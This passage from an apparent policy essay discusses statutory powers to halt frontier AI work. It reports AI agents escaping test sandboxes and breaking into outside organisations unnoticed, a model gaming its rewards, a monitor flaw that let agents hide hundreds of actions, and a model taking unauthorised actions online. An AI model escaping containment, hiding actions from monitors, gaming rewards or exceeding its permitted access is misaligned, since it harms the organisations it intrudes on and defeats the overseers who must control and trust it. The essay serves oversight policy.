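The way OpenAI and Anthropic restarted their work is the best evidence that partial halts are practical. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI examined each research workload separately, and some resumed well before others. It also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries tasks and earns rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. By 1 September it had restarted its largest run but was still holding back some smaller experiments.

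Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused its riskier training environments (the sets of tasks on which a model practises) for several weeks. By the end of August most were running again, and some were waiting for a person to check them. In April, before the incidents, Anthropic had frozen changes to its environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of them and put each of those back into use only after fixing it.

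Stopping a training run doesn't have to waste the training already done, because developers save copies of the model as they go. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training after a model learned to game its rewards, and continued from an earlier copy. OpenAI can also pause a single task while the user reviews it, if its monitor flags possible unauthorised activity by Astra.

These accounts come from the companies, which want to look careful. Gina Neff, a Cambridge technology researcher quoted by tbreak, called OpenAI's August announcement "the case for safety by press release". Her criticism applies more to the companies' claims about safety than to their ability to stop one kind of work while continuing another. OpenAI seems unlikely to have invented a workload-by-workload restart that, by its own account, brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

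The pauses are poor evidence that developers will always stop when they should. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests in July before it understood how the agents had been getting out. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its control over them, and weakened that promise in February. A company could not withdraw a notice when it became inconvenient, as it can with a voluntary pause.

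### What an order can't reach

After a developer publishes a model's weights, a notice can stop the developer from hosting the model or distributing more copies, but it can't recall copies already downloaded. OpenAI expects open models to match the abilities of its escaped agents soon. A halt also prevents less harm if other models can already cause it, as Anthropic argued about Fable 5.

Outsiders can't easily see how a developer uses its models internally. OpenAI's own leaders did not understand what their agents were doing for more than two months, and an inspector would have had no public sign of it until Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Inspectors can't rely on victims to report intrusions either. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations its models had entered, and neither had noticed. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity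 by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A statute would therefore need to make developers report escapes promptly and let inspectors read their logs.

An order causes problems for customers mainly when it stops public access. OpenAI's August pause covered training, so its customers could continue using existing models. A business that has built its accounts or medical records around one model can't switch quickly. An inspector could delay the order for such customers, or let them use an older model in the meantime, but neither would be acceptable if their use of the model created the danger.

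An order may also be hard to enforce across borders. If Larkfield moved L-4 to a rented data centre in another country, a British statute could still bind Larkfield, but an inspector would find it harder to check compliance. The reverse case is worse, because if agents escape from a test in California and break into a company in Leeds, a British inspector may have nobody within reach to serve with a notice. Britain would then depend on an American official with a similar power, or on the developer's goodwill.

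### Is the halt worth its cost?

Richard Posner's formula for injunctions compares the expected harm from waiting with the harm from stopping. An inspector can make the same comparison for each day and each activity that a notice might stop. The numbers here are illustrative.

Suppose the inspector thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that L-4's agents can still escape and do serious damage. If they can, each day brings a 0.5 per cent chance of an incident costing £1 billion. The expected harm per day is

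0.2 × 0.005 × £1 billion = £1 million.

Stopping L-4's use of tools removes 90 per cent of the expected harm, and stopping all work on L-4 removes 98 per cent. The costs in the table include idle computers, delayed research and, in the last row, losses to customers.

| What the notice stops | Harm avoided per day | Cost per day | Net benefit per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-4's use of tools | £0.90m | £0.2m | £0.70m |
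| All work on L-4 | £0.98m | £2m | −£1.02m |
| All work on L-4 and Larkfield's public service | £1m | £12m | −£11m |

The inspector should stop the tools and leave the rest running. Nobody can measure the 20 per cent chance of real danger, but the exact figure hardly matters for this notice. Stopping the tools is justified if the chance is above about 4.4 per cent, so an expert who puts it at 10 per cent and one who puts it at 60 should agree on the order. Closing everything would do more harm than it prevented, even if the danger were certain.

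The size of the possible harm matters much more. If an incident could cost £50 billion, the three options would avoid £45 million, £49 million and £50 million of expected harm a day. Stopping all work on L-4 would then be best, with a net benefit of £47 million a day. Closing the public service as well would cost another £10 million a day and avoid only £1 million more. This would change if the public service itself were the danger, for example because L-4 was already on sale and could help a customer make a weapon.

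On the original figures, four out of five notices would stop work that was safe. The harm these mistakes cause depends on how quickly somebody corrects them.

| Time until a tribunal decides | Expected cost of error, tools only | Expected cost of error, everything stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | £1.6m | £96m |
| 45 days | £7.2m | £432m |
| 22 months, as in Chevron's case | £107m | £6.4bn |

Most developers would not wait 22 months, because they could restart sooner by meeting the condition. Fast appeals matter most to a company that thinks the condition is impossible or pointless. Larkfield could speed up its appeal by keeping exact copies of L-4 and the sandbox as they were on 10 March, so that the tribunal could test them.

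A rushed tribunal could also lift a notice that it should have kept. If L-4 is dangerous, restoring its tools causes £4.5 million of expected harm a day and saves £0.2 million in costs. If the tribunal lifted every mistaken notice but also one in ten of the justified ones, it would save £160,000 a day and lose £86,000, on average across all notices. The benefit would disappear if it lifted nearly one in five justified notices. Ten days is therefore a good target only if the tribunal has experts who can run the tests in that time.

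### Who could judge the risk

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, have more practice in testing frontier models than any other public bodies, but neither has the power to stop a model.

CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), and every leading American developer had agreed to take part. NIST (2026), the standards institute that houses CAISI, says developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the models can do. The agreements are voluntary, and so are any improvements that follow. Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, says CAISI has no statutory authority to delay or block a model. The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, had to come from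 Lutnick under export law. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that a bill in Congress would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million but might not give it the authority to do its job.

AISI is in a similar position. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a member of the House of Lords told a minister in June that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their launch, and that Anthropic had launched the models anyway. The peer wanted AISI to have a statutory power to delay or prevent a launch. The government had said in July 2025 that existing regulators should supervise most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). A year later a minister told Parliament that legislation could eventually follow, but eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security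 Incidents* reported in August that Britain had not announced any compulsory testing.

The testers have real but limited skill. Anthropic admitted in September that its checks before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour as serious as the July break-ins, and it knows its models better than any inspector could. Outsiders can still find things a developer has missed. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI told them it had repaired the faults affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. An inspector under the imagined statute could insist on verifying them.

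Access to models is as important as skill. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models and the models' written reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes this as a pilot, and any of the four companies could decline to take part next time. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wants a regulator that can compel access to models, set conditions for release and intervene when it finds harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

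Parliament could give these powers to AISI or to a separate regulator that AISI advises. Developers currently give AISI access to their models voluntarily, and might share less if AISI could order them to stop work. AISI already advises Ofcom, the communications regulator, so its specialists could also accompany a separate regulator's inspectors. Separating the roles would only partly reassure developers, because AISI's findings could still lead to a notice. Whichever body held the powers would need a legal right of access. A separate regulator still seems better, because the official who signs a notice should not also have to defend the test behind it.

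Another reason not to make AISI the inspector is that it creates some of the same risk as Larkfield. In August it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which AISI had deliberately given the model access. AISI is also part of a government department, and British safety notices have no legal force against the Crown. The new statute would have to apply its duties and notices expressly to government testers.
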